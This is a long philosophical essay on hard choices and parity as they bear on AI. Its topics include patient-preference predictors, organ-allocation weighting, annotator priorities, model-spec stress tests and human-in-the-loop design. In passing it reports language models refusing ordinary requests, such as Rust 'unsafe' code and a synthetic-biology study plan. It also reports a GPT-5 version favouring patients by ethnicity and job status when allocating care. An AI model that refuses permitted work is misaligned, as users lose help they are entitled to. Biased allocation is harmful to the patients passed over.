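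In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer model to help in such cases. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about imaginary medical situations and look for links between their answers and characteristics such as age, education and religion. The model would then estimate what a particular patient would probably want. Critics object that this bases the decision on people who resemble S rather than on S.

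Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version. They would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatment S would want, how far she would want her family involved, and how strong and certain these preferences were. To their knowledge, nobody had built or tested such a system when they wrote. They rely partly on evidence that language models can predict people's film ratings and survey answers, and admit that it is "no small leap" from such predictions to decisions about life and death.

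One objection is that a machine cannot appreciate the patient's reasons, and so cannot respect her autonomy even when it predicts her choice correctly. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to appreciate those reasons either. If a patient told her sister last week that she would refuse a certain treatment, the sister can report this without understanding why. This reply works when the patient has made a decision that someone can report, but it is less convincing when she never decided.

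The philosopher Mainz also objects that patients may care how others work out their preferences. S might hate the idea of a model searching through her social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that people could decline the model or restrict its sources, but this helps only those who were asked in time. They take no position on what to do about patients who weren't. Some patients would rather leave the matter to their families, but Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want.

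In practice, nobody can check a model's prediction against what an unconscious patient would have chosen. The nearest substitute is what she once said about imaginary cases, but people do not always choose as they said they would. Language models also tend to sound confident whether or not they have grounds for it. Earp and colleagues suggest that the model should report how uncertain its prediction is, partly because some patients would have been unsure.

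Hard choices make this last point more serious. Suppose two treatments are on a par for a patient. She might have committed to either, and there may be no fact about which she *would* have chosen. A forecast of 50 per cent could then be accurate but useless to the surrogate, who could not tell it apart from a forecast based on too few emails. Someone still has to select a treatment, but they need not pretend that the surrogate has committed on the patient's behalf. The comparison therefore supports using a forecast much more strongly when Jane is in hospital than when she is at her desk with a day to spare.

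### If caring creates the reason

The case against handing over the commitment relies on Chang's idea that the missing reason has to come from Jane's will. Joshi (2022), in *Can we outsource all the reasons?*, proposes a different source. He argues that we cannot trace all our reasons to facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, which is what he means by "outsourcing" them. He is not referring to AI.

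Joshi's main example is Carla, who has a thousand dollars to give to either the opera or the theatre. The two are equally valuable, as she knows, and her gift would do as much good at either, but she values the opera more. Joshi thinks she plainly has more reason to give to the opera, and not just because doing so would please her. Even if she had taken a pill that would make her forget the gift as soon as she made it, he thinks she would still have more reason to give to the opera. But if she had stopped caring about opera, he thinks she might as well flip a coin, even if she had been going for years.

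For Joshi, valuing something means being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it and being disposed to treat certain facts as reasons. People can be wrong about what they value in this sense. Salim, a student from a family of lawyers, believes he has most reason to go into law, but he really cares about teaching. Joshi thinks Salim could will prestige and money to be reasons for a legal career and still have more reason to teach. He also suspects that Chang has the order backwards, since people normally weigh reasons to decide what to will.

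If Jane's reasons work like Salim's, an AI system could be a much better deputy than Chang allows. It might detect that Jane writes about painting with an excitement she never shows about banking, and so identify her reasons better than she can. But it could also repeat Salim's mistake. A system that had read only his emails home might well have recommended law. Joshi expects Salim to find out what he values by trying things, perhaps a year of teaching or a job as a paralegal.

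Joshi's view also leaves some choices hard. He calls Carla's case easy because she cares more about one side. But Jane may care deeply about both security and novelty, and may have taken this into account when she found the careers on a par. Chang already accepts that desires can ground given reasons, so she could count what Jane cares about among the given reasons that have run out. A system that studied Jane's values might discover that her choice was never hard, but if it was hard, studying her values would not settle it.

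### When the forecasts diverge

A forecast could be about what Jane would want if she knew more and thought more clearly, rather than about Jane as she is. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's wishes extrapolated in this way. He illustrated the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and handing him box A would not help him.

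Fred's case is easy because one missing fact explains his mistake. Yudkowsky calls it *spread* when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. When the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, he wants the system to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". If the unpredictability becomes too great, the system leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

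Yudkowsky also sets a higher standard for steering people towards something than for stopping them from losing it. Suppose there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would adore cheesecake for reasons we cannot now understand. He thinks this might not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, an 80 per cent forecast that Jane will commit to painting is a good reason to keep the place at the art school open, but a much weaker reason to turn down the bank.

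Yudkowsky's rule does not quite match Chang's view, because a choice can be predictable even when the options are on a par. Jane's friends might be 99 per cent sure that she will commit to painting, although the careers are on a par. With almost no spread, his rule would give the system little reason to wait, but on Chang's view Jane would still have to commit. A choice may also be unpredictable without parity, only because the system knows too little about her.

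The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always one idealised person whose wishes a system could forecast. Many people think that what is valuable for someone depends on what they would value under ideal conditions, such as having full information. But information does not by itself settle a conflict between two things a person values. If Jane spent her first year of reflection among painters, she might also end up with different values than if she had spent it among bankers, even if she eventually learned the same facts. Carlsmith allows that the idealised versions of a person may agree about a good deal. He thinks, for example, that hardly any of his own would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Such agreement could rule out careers that Jane would hate, but it might not settle which of the remaining two she should choose.

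An idealised Jane would also have to decide what to do. She could not ask what she would choose under ideal conditions, because she is already in them. Carlsmith, partly inspired by Chang, concludes that at some point a person has to make a choice that creates a standard instead of trying to match one. He admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from arbitrary picking. He also thinks people are free to reject their idealised selves, even if all those selves agree. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free to disown that self.

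On this view, idealised selves are advisers, and a person decides how far to trust them. Suppose the assistant could simulate a thousand well-informed Janes, and 700 of them committed to painting. Jane would learn something useful about herself. But if will-based reasons are private, each simulated Jane could at most create a reason for herself, just as Jane's sister could, so the real Jane would not yet have a will-based reason to paint.

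## Who settles hard choices when one system serves many people?

When the assistant chose a career for Jane, she was the one who had to live with the result. A rule for allocating donated livers affects everyone on the waiting list, and when one patient gets a liver, the others usually can't have it. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* distinguishes fitting a decision to one patient's values from deciding between two patients who need the same ventilator. Both patients want the ventilator, so asking them what they value will not settle who should get it.

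The liver study that Wang used as an example has a companion page, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues' *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, which describes the policies they simulated with American data from 2010 and 2011. Some policies divide the country into districts, and others draw circles around the donor's hospital. One kind deals with the most urgent patients separately and ranks everyone else by a score:

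score = severity − λ × distance

Severity measures how ill the patient is, distance is the number of miles to the donor's hospital, and λ (lambda) is the number of points a patient loses per mile. Suppose Ann has a severity of 32 and is 400 miles away, while Bob has a severity of 28 and is 100 miles away. If λ is 0.01, Ann scores 28 and Bob 27, so Ann gets the liver. If λ is 0.02, Ann scores 24 and Bob 26, so Bob gets it.

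The computer cannot rank anyone until someone sets λ, which determines how much distance counts against illness. Leaving distance out is also a decision, because it sets λ to zero. Whoever enters 0.02 has made a decision too, perhaps without noticing. Lung allocation involves the same kind of choice. In an example from *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024), a larger weight on medical urgency might have put a different patient first.

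Some choices about allocating livers are not hard in Chang's sense. When Bertsimas and colleagues replaced the usual severity score with one based on machine learning and kept the existing districts, their simulations showed an average of 418 fewer deaths a year. If that figure is right and the new score has no serious drawback, the new score is simply better. Choosing how far livers should travel is more difficult. *Reducing Travel While Improving Geographic Equity* (Mankowski, Wood and colleagues, 2020) compared three policies in another simulation. The results for two of them, averaged over ten runs, were as follows.

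| | Livers travel further | Livers stay closer |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 233 miles | 54 miles |
| Organs that go by air | 74% | 40% |
| Transplants | 6,091 | 6,201 |
| Deaths on the waiting list | 1,090 | 1,247 |

Longer journeys mean 157 fewer deaths on the waiting list, but also 110 fewer transplants and many more livers transported by air. The third policy has a median distance of 93 miles, 6,118 transplants and 1,263 deaths on the waiting list. It does worse than the second on every measure in the table, so it belongs on a shortlist only if it does better on something else, such as fairness between regions.

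Someone who cares only about deaths on the waiting list will think the first policy is better. Someone who also cares about the number of transplants, the cost of flights and how patients do after surgery may think neither policy is better. If that person would still think so if the first policy saved one more patient, the two policies pass the small-improvement test and may be on a par.

Even so, the two policies are not on a par for every patient. A very sick woman who lives far from most donors might survive under the first policy and die under the second. The makers of Jane's assistant could tell her that banking was no worse for her than painting, but nobody could tell this woman that the second policy was no worse for her than the first. When a choice affects many people, some of them can lose a great deal even if the options are on a par overall. Those people need to know why the people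 who chose were entitled to choose.

Others will deny that the choice is hard. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes a proposal by the medical ethicist Robert Veatch to rank principles such as equal treatment above principles about producing the most benefit. Anyone who accepts that ranking may think the fairer policy is better even if it saves fewer lives. A country may therefore have to decide whether the choice is hard before it can decide how to allocate livers.

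In the United States, public and private bodies share this work. Carnegie Mellon University reports that a federal rule adopted in 1998 forbids policies based on a candidate's place of residence. This limits what a policy can do but does not set λ. According to Kasiske (2020), as of 2020 a national transplant network set the policies, and a private organisation ran the network under a government contract. Patients can at least find out who set the rule and argue with them about it.

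### Hard choices in building a system

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz say in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that engineers face choices like the value of λ throughout the development of an AI system. They borrow the idea of parity from Chang, but she developed it for a single person or authority weighing options. The people affected by an AI system have different interests and unequal power, so Dobbe and colleagues regard hard choices about its design as political. They think developers should not make these choices on other people's behalf.

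Instead, they propose that developers make *sociotechnical commitments*, which are pledges to the people affected about how the system is meant to operate. "Sociotechnical" means that the pledge covers the people and institutions around the system as well as the software. These pledges are closer to promises than to commitments in Chang's sense, because people could hold a company to its pledge even if the company had not put its will behind anything.

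Dobbe and colleagues find a dilemma at each of four stages of development. The table describes each dilemma in plainer words and adds what it might mean for livers.

| Stage | Dilemma | In the case of livers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: what the system is for | Hearing more people or reaching a decision | Do people who may need a liver one day have a say, or only patients already on the list? |
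| Featurization: what the system represents | Leaving out something important or representing it badly | Does the score include travel time, age or poverty? |
| Optimization: what counts as doing well | Meeting the specification or working safely in practice | What is λ, and do the simulated results hold up in real hospitals? |
| Integration: how people live with the system | Letting people leave or giving them a say | How can a patient who has no other waiting list to join challenge the rule? |

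Different people have a part at each stage of a system's life. At the start, everyone affected should help negotiate what the system must do and who is responsible for what. Later, they should be able to challenge the engineers' assumptions about what to measure, before those assumptions are built into the software, where they are hard to see. Engineers and experts in the field then test the system, including for concerns that the mathematics leaves out. Once it is running, its managers should make sure people can still object or stop using it. For example, a city could let vulnerable groups opt out of its facial recognition system.

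Objections are central to the proposal by Dobbe and colleagues. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat dissent as the way a democracy learns that a law or policy needs changing. They want developers to keep open the option of not building a system if people still disagree about what it should represent.

This is useful for finding where developers may be settling something without realising it, but less useful for telling which of those choices are hard in Chang's sense. A liver system should both meet its specification and work safely in hospitals, and having too little time to test for both is a shortage of resources, not a case of parity. People can also disagree about a choice that is not hard. For example, rural patients may think one policy is clearly better while urban patients are just as sure of the other.

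The advice not to build also has limits. A city can do without facial recognition, but doctors have to give each donated liver to somebody, and they will follow some rule or habit even if nobody writes software for it. When a choice has to be settled somehow, continued dissent is a reason to revisit the settlement but cannot prevent one.

### Can a group commit?

Suppose a nine-member transplant board finds the two liver policies on a par. It votes five to four to keep livers closer to where they are donated, because surgeons can then perform more transplants. On Chang's theory, a commitment would make the number of transplants a will-based reason for that policy. But it is not obvious whose will would create that reason.

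If a board commits to a policy by a vote of five to four, it must do so through rules that count a majority vote as the board's own act. The will of the five who won is not enough. Each of them may have committed to the policy, but that would give each a private reason, which would disappear when they changed their mind or retired. The four who lost may not have committed to anything. Under these rules, the board can stand by its policy after all nine members have left, and a later majority can withdraw it.

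Chang has suggested that courts and similar institutions can create will-based reasons, so she may welcome this result. But it fits awkwardly with her view that a commitment, unlike a promise, needs no norm to create a reason, because the board's act depends on a norm about counting votes. She could answer that the norm only determines what the board wills, and that this willing creates the reason. That answer is consistent, but it uses "willing" for both what Jane does alone at night and what a board does by voting, and these may not be the same kind of act.

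Even if the board can commit, patients who opposed the policy do not acquire its will-based reason. If they should accept the policy, it is for ordinary reasons, such as that someone had to decide, the vote was fair, and hospitals now rely on the result. These reasons could hold even if no group had ever committed to anything in Chang's sense, so the board's authority does not depend on hybrid voluntarism.

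Groups also face a difficulty that Jane doesn't. Suppose three members of a board rank plans A, B and C, along with a version of A that wastes $1 million.

| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | A | A with waste | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A | A with waste |
| Carol | C | A | A with waste | B |

The board starts with A. Ben and Carol vote to replace it with C. Asha and Ben then vote to replace C with B, and Asha and Carol vote to replace B with the wasteful version of A. All three members think this final plan is worse than the one they started with. Yet each has a consistent ranking and finds no two plans on a par. Jane lost her £100 because her options were on a par, but majority voting can cause a group the same kind of loss without any parity. The rule that protected Jane would help here too. If the board refuses to adopt any plan that all its members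 think is worse than one it has already turned down, it will stop at B.

Whether or not groups can commit, some have a better claim than others to settle a hard choice for people who disagree. A legislature's claim comes largely from its voters. Its members can openly say that neither liver policy is better and then vote for one, without having to show that the other was a mistake. Voters who dislike the result can replace them.

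A judge, by contrast, must give the plaintiff and the defendant an answer even when her reasons have run out, but we expect her to justify her verdict by the law and not by what she has chosen to care about. Her verdict may then guide other judges in similar cases. In that way a court can come to treat a consideration as decisive when the law had not previously made it so, which is about as close as a court comes to committing. Such precedents develop slowly, and higher courts can correct them as they do.

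A company that develops an AI system acts partly like a legislature and partly like a judge. It writes general rules for a large number of people, though they did not elect it, and its system decides particular cases, often with no way to appeal. Users who agree to the company's terms may authorise it to settle some things for them, much as Jane could have told her assistant to choose. But their agreement cannot authorise the company to settle things for people who never agreed, such as patients whose hospital buys the system.

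### Who decides what a language model puts first?

Language models often have to answer questions on which values conflict. A user who feels tired and cannot concentrate may want an answer that is accurate, sends them to a doctor if necessary, and does not frighten them. There may be no answer that is best on all three counts. Developers often train models by showing people, or other models, two answers and asking which is better. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study how much these judges, called annotators, decide for themselves.

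They took two public collections of human judgements about pairs of answers, one from Anthropic and the other called PKU-SafeRLHF, and a list of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. In the remaining pairs, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

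Even when the principles agreed on which answer was better, annotators preferred the other answer 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's collection and 14.4 per cent in the other collection. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which may be too harsh. The annotators could have been following a sensible principle that was not on the list, or GPT-4o could have misjudged which answer the principles favoured. But the figures suggest that a published list of principles is a poor guide to what annotators will reward.

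When principles conflicted, the researchers worked out which ones each annotator tended to put first. The people who judged Anthropic's collection gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories and low priority to being helpful, as expected, since that part of the collection was about avoiding harm. GPT-4o ranked about 35 per cent of the pairs of principles differently from those people, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, about 53 per cent. A version of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained on the human judgements still differed on 71 per cent. So the annotators make many of these choices, but training does not reliably pass their priorities on to the model.

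The companies choose the annotators and decide how much to tell them. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI selected its annotators partly by whether they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic also had a model judge answers by written principles, which it called a constitution. By Anthropic's account then, the model drew one principle at a time, so each judgement depended partly on which one it drew. The constitution gave no rule for which principle should take priority when they conflicted.

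In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts on a much larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's model Claude had expressed in conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50 per cent. The researchers produced over 410,000 requests, focused on about 300,000 of them, and collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

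Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. If six models scored 5 and the other six scored 2, the standard deviation would be exactly 1.5. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The researchers wrote the requests to provoke conflict and favoured those that caused disagreement when they removed similar ones, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in everyday conversations.

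The models' priorities also differed by company. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Google's Gemini tended to prioritize emotional depth, and models from OpenAI and xAI tended to prioritize efficiency. These priorities may be only fixed preferences produced by training, not commitments. But a person who asks for advice still gets a different balance of values depending on which company's model answers.

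### What the rulebooks leave open

A written rulebook could in principle settle these conflicts in public. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, and Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against the version available in 2025. That version settled some matters in the user's favour. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model is supposed to write it without raising moral concerns. The spec reserved other matters for OpenAI, with restrictions on dangerous content under a heading about staying "in bounds".

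The model had to decide much of what lay between. Its instructions were to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid helping with harm. If someone asks for information that could serve either research or an attack, and the document does not list the danger, the model has to decide which instruction matters more. The document also required an objective point of view. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model's answer emphasized fairness to the poor and another's emphasized the market. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both answers broke this rule, but doubt that a truly neutral answer always exists.

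Three models from different companies checked whether answers obeyed the document, and a majority vote decided the result. All five OpenAI models failed the check on 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1 per cent of the requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. The checkers agreed with each other on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers, depending on the pair. For example, one user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis for friends, and the model refused. According to one checker, the refusal respected the user's real interests, while according to another, the user was entitled to have the family's own text rewritten.

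These results show that the rulebook leaves conflicts unresolved, but they do not show that the answers were on a par, and sometimes one was plainly better. Some models refused requests for a plan for studying synthetic biology and for code using an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust called "unsafe". Zhang and colleagues reasonably regard those refusals as mistakes. In another case, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun from household items, and the checkers passed them all. Some of the models also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, which made their answers more useful, though nothing in the document distinguished those answers from a bare refusal.

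Buyl and colleagues could not have found parity either, because they call an annotator *indifferent* whenever the annotator prefers neither answer. That definition does not distinguish two equally good answers from two answers on a par. A conflict of principles also does not establish parity, as Wang's two baskets of fruit showed. To look for parity, the researchers would need the small-improvement test.

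How a company should respond depends on why the models disagree. If one answer is better, the company should correct the models that give the worse one. If the rulebook is merely unclear, its writers can add an example. If two answers are on a par, a clearer rule will make the models more consistent, but its writers, like whoever sets λ, will have chosen between the answers rather than discovered which was right.

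### One settlement, millions of users

A judge with an unusual view of the law affects the people who come before her, and a higher court may overrule her. Buyl and colleagues contrast this with a language model, which can apply its way of resolving a conflict across millions of interactions as soon as the company releases it. Each interaction may look too minor to deserve attention.

Suppose a million people face a choice like Jane's, and banking and painting are on a par for each of them. If they decided for themselves, perhaps half would become painters. If they all follow an assistant that always leans slightly towards banking, none will. Each person's career is no worse for them than the alternative, but the country has half a million fewer painters, and the new bankers have twice as many rivals for the same jobs. Two options can be on a par for each person considered separately, but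 not when everyone takes the same one. An engineer who tested the assistant on one user at a time would miss this problem.

With livers, however, we want the choice settled the same way for everyone. If λ were 0.01 on Mondays and 0.02 on Tuesdays, Ann's life might depend on the day of the week. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Buyl and colleagues cite, held that similar cases demand similar treatment, and patients competing for the same organs have a strong claim to such treatment. People choosing careers do not need to follow a common rule, and a society has good reasons to want them to choose differently. The transplant board therefore has to settle the question for everyone, but the company behind a career assistant has no comparable need.

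A model can also impose a common rule that nobody chose. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* examined 30,618 decisions in which a version of GPT-5 chose between patients with the same stated need, prognosis and expected benefit. On those facts the patients had equal claims, so a fair lottery would have given each a 50 per cent chance. But the model had an estimated 80.7 per cent chance of choosing an Indigenous patient over a white one, and a 30.5 per cent chance of choosing someone with a high-status job over an hourly or service worker.

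This reverses the advantage that wealthy and well-connected patients often have in hospitals, and some people might defend it for that reason. But it is still a policy, and a public body that wanted it would have to propose it, answer objections and check that it was legal. A hospital that used the model to choose between patients could adopt the policy without anyone there knowing it existed.

People who dislike a model's priorities, such as a user who finds an assistant too cautious, can sometimes switch to another company's model. Dobbe and colleagues call this exit. But each model also has its own priorities on thousands of other matters, and the user has to accept them all. Patients usually cannot switch, because the hospital chooses the software.

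People also need to know what the model is doing before they can leave or complain. Anyone who learns the value of λ can work out why Bob got the liver and Ann did not, and can argue for a different number. But someone who asks a language model for advice sees one answer, which may be reasonable. The model's leaning shows only when somebody compares thousands of answers, which few users or hospitals can do.

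## What should an AI system do when it meets a hard choice?

Whoever runs a liver allocation system or a career assistant has to decide what it does when options are on a par. Wang describes three policies, in which the system hands the choice to a person, picks at random, or resolves the choice itself by adjusting its own objectives. Chang defends handing the choice to a person. Wang reaches no verdict, but he thinks that if some choices should be neither handed to a person nor made at random, we have reason to try building systems that can resolve them.

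### Chang's parity model

In 2021 Chang wrote that if engineers could not get AI to respect human values, people should use it as an enhanced calculator and not let it make decisions for them. She is less keen on this in the later *Human in the Loop!*. She doubts that any government could enforce such a limit worldwide, and points out that algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage and which news people read. She would rather make machines that make decisions safe by keeping a "human in the loop", that is, by requiring human input at important moments.

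Engineers already involve people in machines' decisions in several ways. They may require a person to launch an autonomous weapon, let a person cancel a machine's decision, or have a person set the weights it uses. Some systems that are unsure what people value watch them or ask them. These systems are trying to learn something already settled about people's values, but in a hard choice there may be nothing settled to learn. In *Making hard choices*, an interview in New Philosopher, Chang imagines a god "or AI" that knows every detail of life as a lumberjack and life as a journalist, and says that even a god would find the choice hard. On her view, the machine should ask because the person can commit, so it would have to ask even if it knew more than the person did.

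Oxford's Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a system of this kind, with recruitment as a main use. Suppose a university uses one to appoint a lecturer. It would work roughly like this:

1. The university gives the system its criteria, such as research and teaching.
2. The system compares the candidates, allowing for parity as well as the three familiar relations.
3. If one candidate is better, it says so. If the best two are on a par, it stops and flags the choice to the hiring committee. (Wang quotes Chang as saying that the machine should "halt its processing and await human input".)
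4. The committee discusses what matters most for this post and, if it can, commits to something, say teaching.
5. The committee appoints the better teacher, and the system updates its algorithm to reflect the commitment.

The committee might also drift at step 4, choosing the researcher because the meeting has overrun. On Chang's theory, drifting creates no new reason, so the system should record the appointment without changing how it compares the next two candidates. But the committee may press the same button whether it drifts or commits, so the system can't tell which happened from the button press alone. The system could require the committee to state what it is committing to, but this wouldn't be reliable evidence of commitment, because a tired chair could type "research" just to end the meeting.

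Deciding what matters at step 4 is also risky, because the committee has already met the candidates. It may decide that research matters most because it likes the researcher, perhaps because of where they went to school. Employers often fix their criteria in advance to prevent this. The system could reduce the risk by reporting only that one finalist is stronger in research and the other in teaching, and naming them after the committee has committed to research or teaching.

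Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead the project behind the model. The project has a grant from a programme run with UKRI, the British public research funder. AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, lists the project among the work it supports. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* reports that the programme gave twenty projects seed grants of up to £200,000. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes Chang and Hawes's project as a modest one-year project using simplified "toy" models. As of October 2026, the project seems to have published accounts of its aims but no results, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well its tools recognise hard choices, or whether the people who use them commit or drift.

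The team was also building a prototype app that uses language models. A user enters a choice, and the app judges whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and draws out commitments that could resolve it. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, agrees that AI can help people create will-based reasons. But he concludes that when the options' values do not determine the rational choice, AI's help does not change that. The app could therefore help Jane commit to a career, but it could not find out which one she ought to commit to. It might still influence her, since a commitment the app suggests is easier to make than one she has to think of herself.

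### The case against asking

A system can stop and ask only if there is time for someone to answer. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand a question and answer it, the car will have gone nearly 70 metres, and the situation it asked about will be over. Halting in the road to wait for an answer would be dangerous too. Wang expects similar problems in automated share trading, healthcare and war. Goodman is leading an early-stage project, which also involves Chang, to help senior American and British commanders recognise hard choices in war games and in the field. An algorithm that asks a commander to reflect may be useless during an attack, even if it is valuable the night before an operation.

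Frequent questions also defeat the purpose of delegating. As Wang says, people often build AI agents so that they no longer have to make certain choices. Chang's own view makes this problem worse, because she thinks people face hard choices all the time. If Jane's assistant makes forty small choices a day for her, and a quarter of them are between options on a par, it would interrupt her ten times a day.

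Her answers would also soon be worth very little. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher cites studies of *automation bias*, people's tendency to go along with a machine's recommendations to save effort. By the tenth question of the day, Jane may approve whatever is at the top of the screen. She has committed to nothing, but the system may treat her tap as a commitment and update its algorithm. The designer who ordered the options then has more influence than Jane, although the decision is logged as hers. If something goes wrong, she may get the blame. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, a *moral crumple zone*, in which the user of an automated system absorbs responsibility for harm although she had no say in the system's design.

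The user can also be the wrong person to ask. A passenger in a self-driving car has an interest in how the car divides risk between the passenger and a cyclist, and the cyclist has no chance to answer.

Chang has a partial reply to the complaint about frequency. Since the system updates its algorithm after each commitment, one answer can settle many later choices, provided that they resemble the first and that the person is still committed. She also does not object to a coin toss that saves time, so a car that picks because it has half a second to act need not break her rule. There is still a good case for asking the person about choices that are rare, slow and important, and these are the ones she usually discusses, such as careers, children and where to live.

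### Picking at random

Wang says that random selection is faster and cheaper than the alternatives, and maybe fairer. A computer can draw a number instantly, without waiting for its user. Whether the draw is fairer depends on the case. Danaher borrows an example from the legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, in which three sailors are on a raft that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. If they draw lots, each has the same chance, and nobody has to say whose life is worth least. A draw between the two lecturers would likewise protect them from the committee's prejudices. But fairness is no reason to draw lots between Jane's two careers, because she is the only candidate for both.

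The drawback of picking at random is a loss of accountability. If the unsuccessful lecturer asks why the other one got the job, the only true answer is that a random draw picked the other one. Even if a draw makes the agent less accountable, as Wang argues, the people behind it can still defend their judgements that the two candidates were on a par and that a draw should settle the matter. If the system also keeps a record of the comparison and the draw, an outsider can check that the draw wasn't rigged and that neither candidate was better. The lecturer still gets no reason for losing, but if the candidates really were on a par, any reason based on their merits would have been invented.

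### Letting the system resolve the choice

Wang thinks that systems able to resolve hard choices might fit better with human values that have no exact weights, earn more trust, be more accountable and make it less misleading to learn from people's choices. He also sees risks that such systems will be misaligned, less secure and harder to interpret. He adds that we may want to make some trade-offs between values ourselves, even if machines become able to make them.

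Most of these gains seem to come from recognising hard choices, which a system could do without resolving any. If an assistant tells Sartre's student that neither option is better and leaves him to decide, it does not force an exact weighting on him or give him reason to suspect that it finds such choices easy.

To justify resolution, Wang needs cases that suit neither asking nor picking. Suppose a space probe will be out of contact with Earth for ten years and can survey either a moon's ice or its rocks, and the two surveys are on a par. The probe can't ask anyone, and if it draws a new random number every morning, it will end up with two half-finished surveys. But it could draw once, store the result and keep to it. Resolution would be justified only where a stored draw is not enough because it matters that the system has changed its own objectives. That matters for Sartre's student, who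 remakes himself by deciding, but it is hard to see who would benefit if the probe changed its objectives.

### Sparing people the choice

Danaher has a different reason for handing some choices to machines, which is that making such choices hurts people. He calls a choice *tragic* when moral obligations or values conflict and any decision sacrifices something that still matters afterwards. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Following Bernard Williams, Danaher compares such conflicts to conflicts between desires rather than between beliefs. A man who learns that he was married on a Saturday stops believing that it was a Friday. But if he turns down a fellowship in New York to spend the summer in Aruba, he may go on regretting the lost fellowship.

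Tragic choices need not be hard in Chang's sense. If the doctor ought to save the younger patient, the options are not on a par, but she may still think about the older one for years. Sorbet and apple pie can be on a par, which would make choosing between them hard in Chang's sense but not tragic.

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that nothing was lost, by getting someone else to choose, or by choosing and living with the guilt and blame. Getting someone else to choose may only move the distress to that person. Facebook, for example, employs moderators to look at traumatic material so that its users do not have to. Present-day machines give no sign of suffering like this, so a hospital that let software allocate its ventilators could spare its doctors the choice without burdening anybody else.

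The doctors would not get this relief if everyone still held them responsible for what the software did. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine causes harm and no person can properly answer for it. Most see such gaps as a problem to solve or explain away. Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a gap, because the relief depends on accepting that the choice was not the doctors' responsibility. He adds that the software must be reliable and take account of the values in conflict, and that people who delegate too much may lose their moral skills.

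Critics can reply that a lottery does not suffer either, and is much simpler. Danaher agrees that lotteries suit some cases, but says that others, such as dividing money between many hospitals, need weighing. This answer works when careful weighing would show that one option is better. When the options are on a par, weighing does not identify a better one, so a lottery would spare the doctors just as well and would be easier to explain to patients.

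Another objection comes from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. If hospital managers would have been responsible for an allocation they made themselves, he sees no reason why they should escape responsibility by handing the decision to a machine. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless whatever the outcome, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field. He also doubts that anyone should have to bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice.

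Danaher is persuasive about blame, but a European Commission report he cites distinguishes blaming someone for a harm from giving a public account of it and from paying compensation. Even if the older patient's daughter doesn't want the doctor punished, she may want to know why her father did not get the ventilator, and she may need money. Danaher accepts that a social insurance fund could pay her, but his argument gives no good reason to deny her an explanation.

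A responsibility gap can also help people obscure their own responsibility by passing decisions to something else, which Rubel, Castro and Pham call *agency laundering*. Their example is Facebook, which appealed to the complexity of its algorithms when people discovered that its system had helped advertisers target anti-Semites. Danaher would require an open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes the gap smaller, because somebody is still answerable for deciding to delegate.

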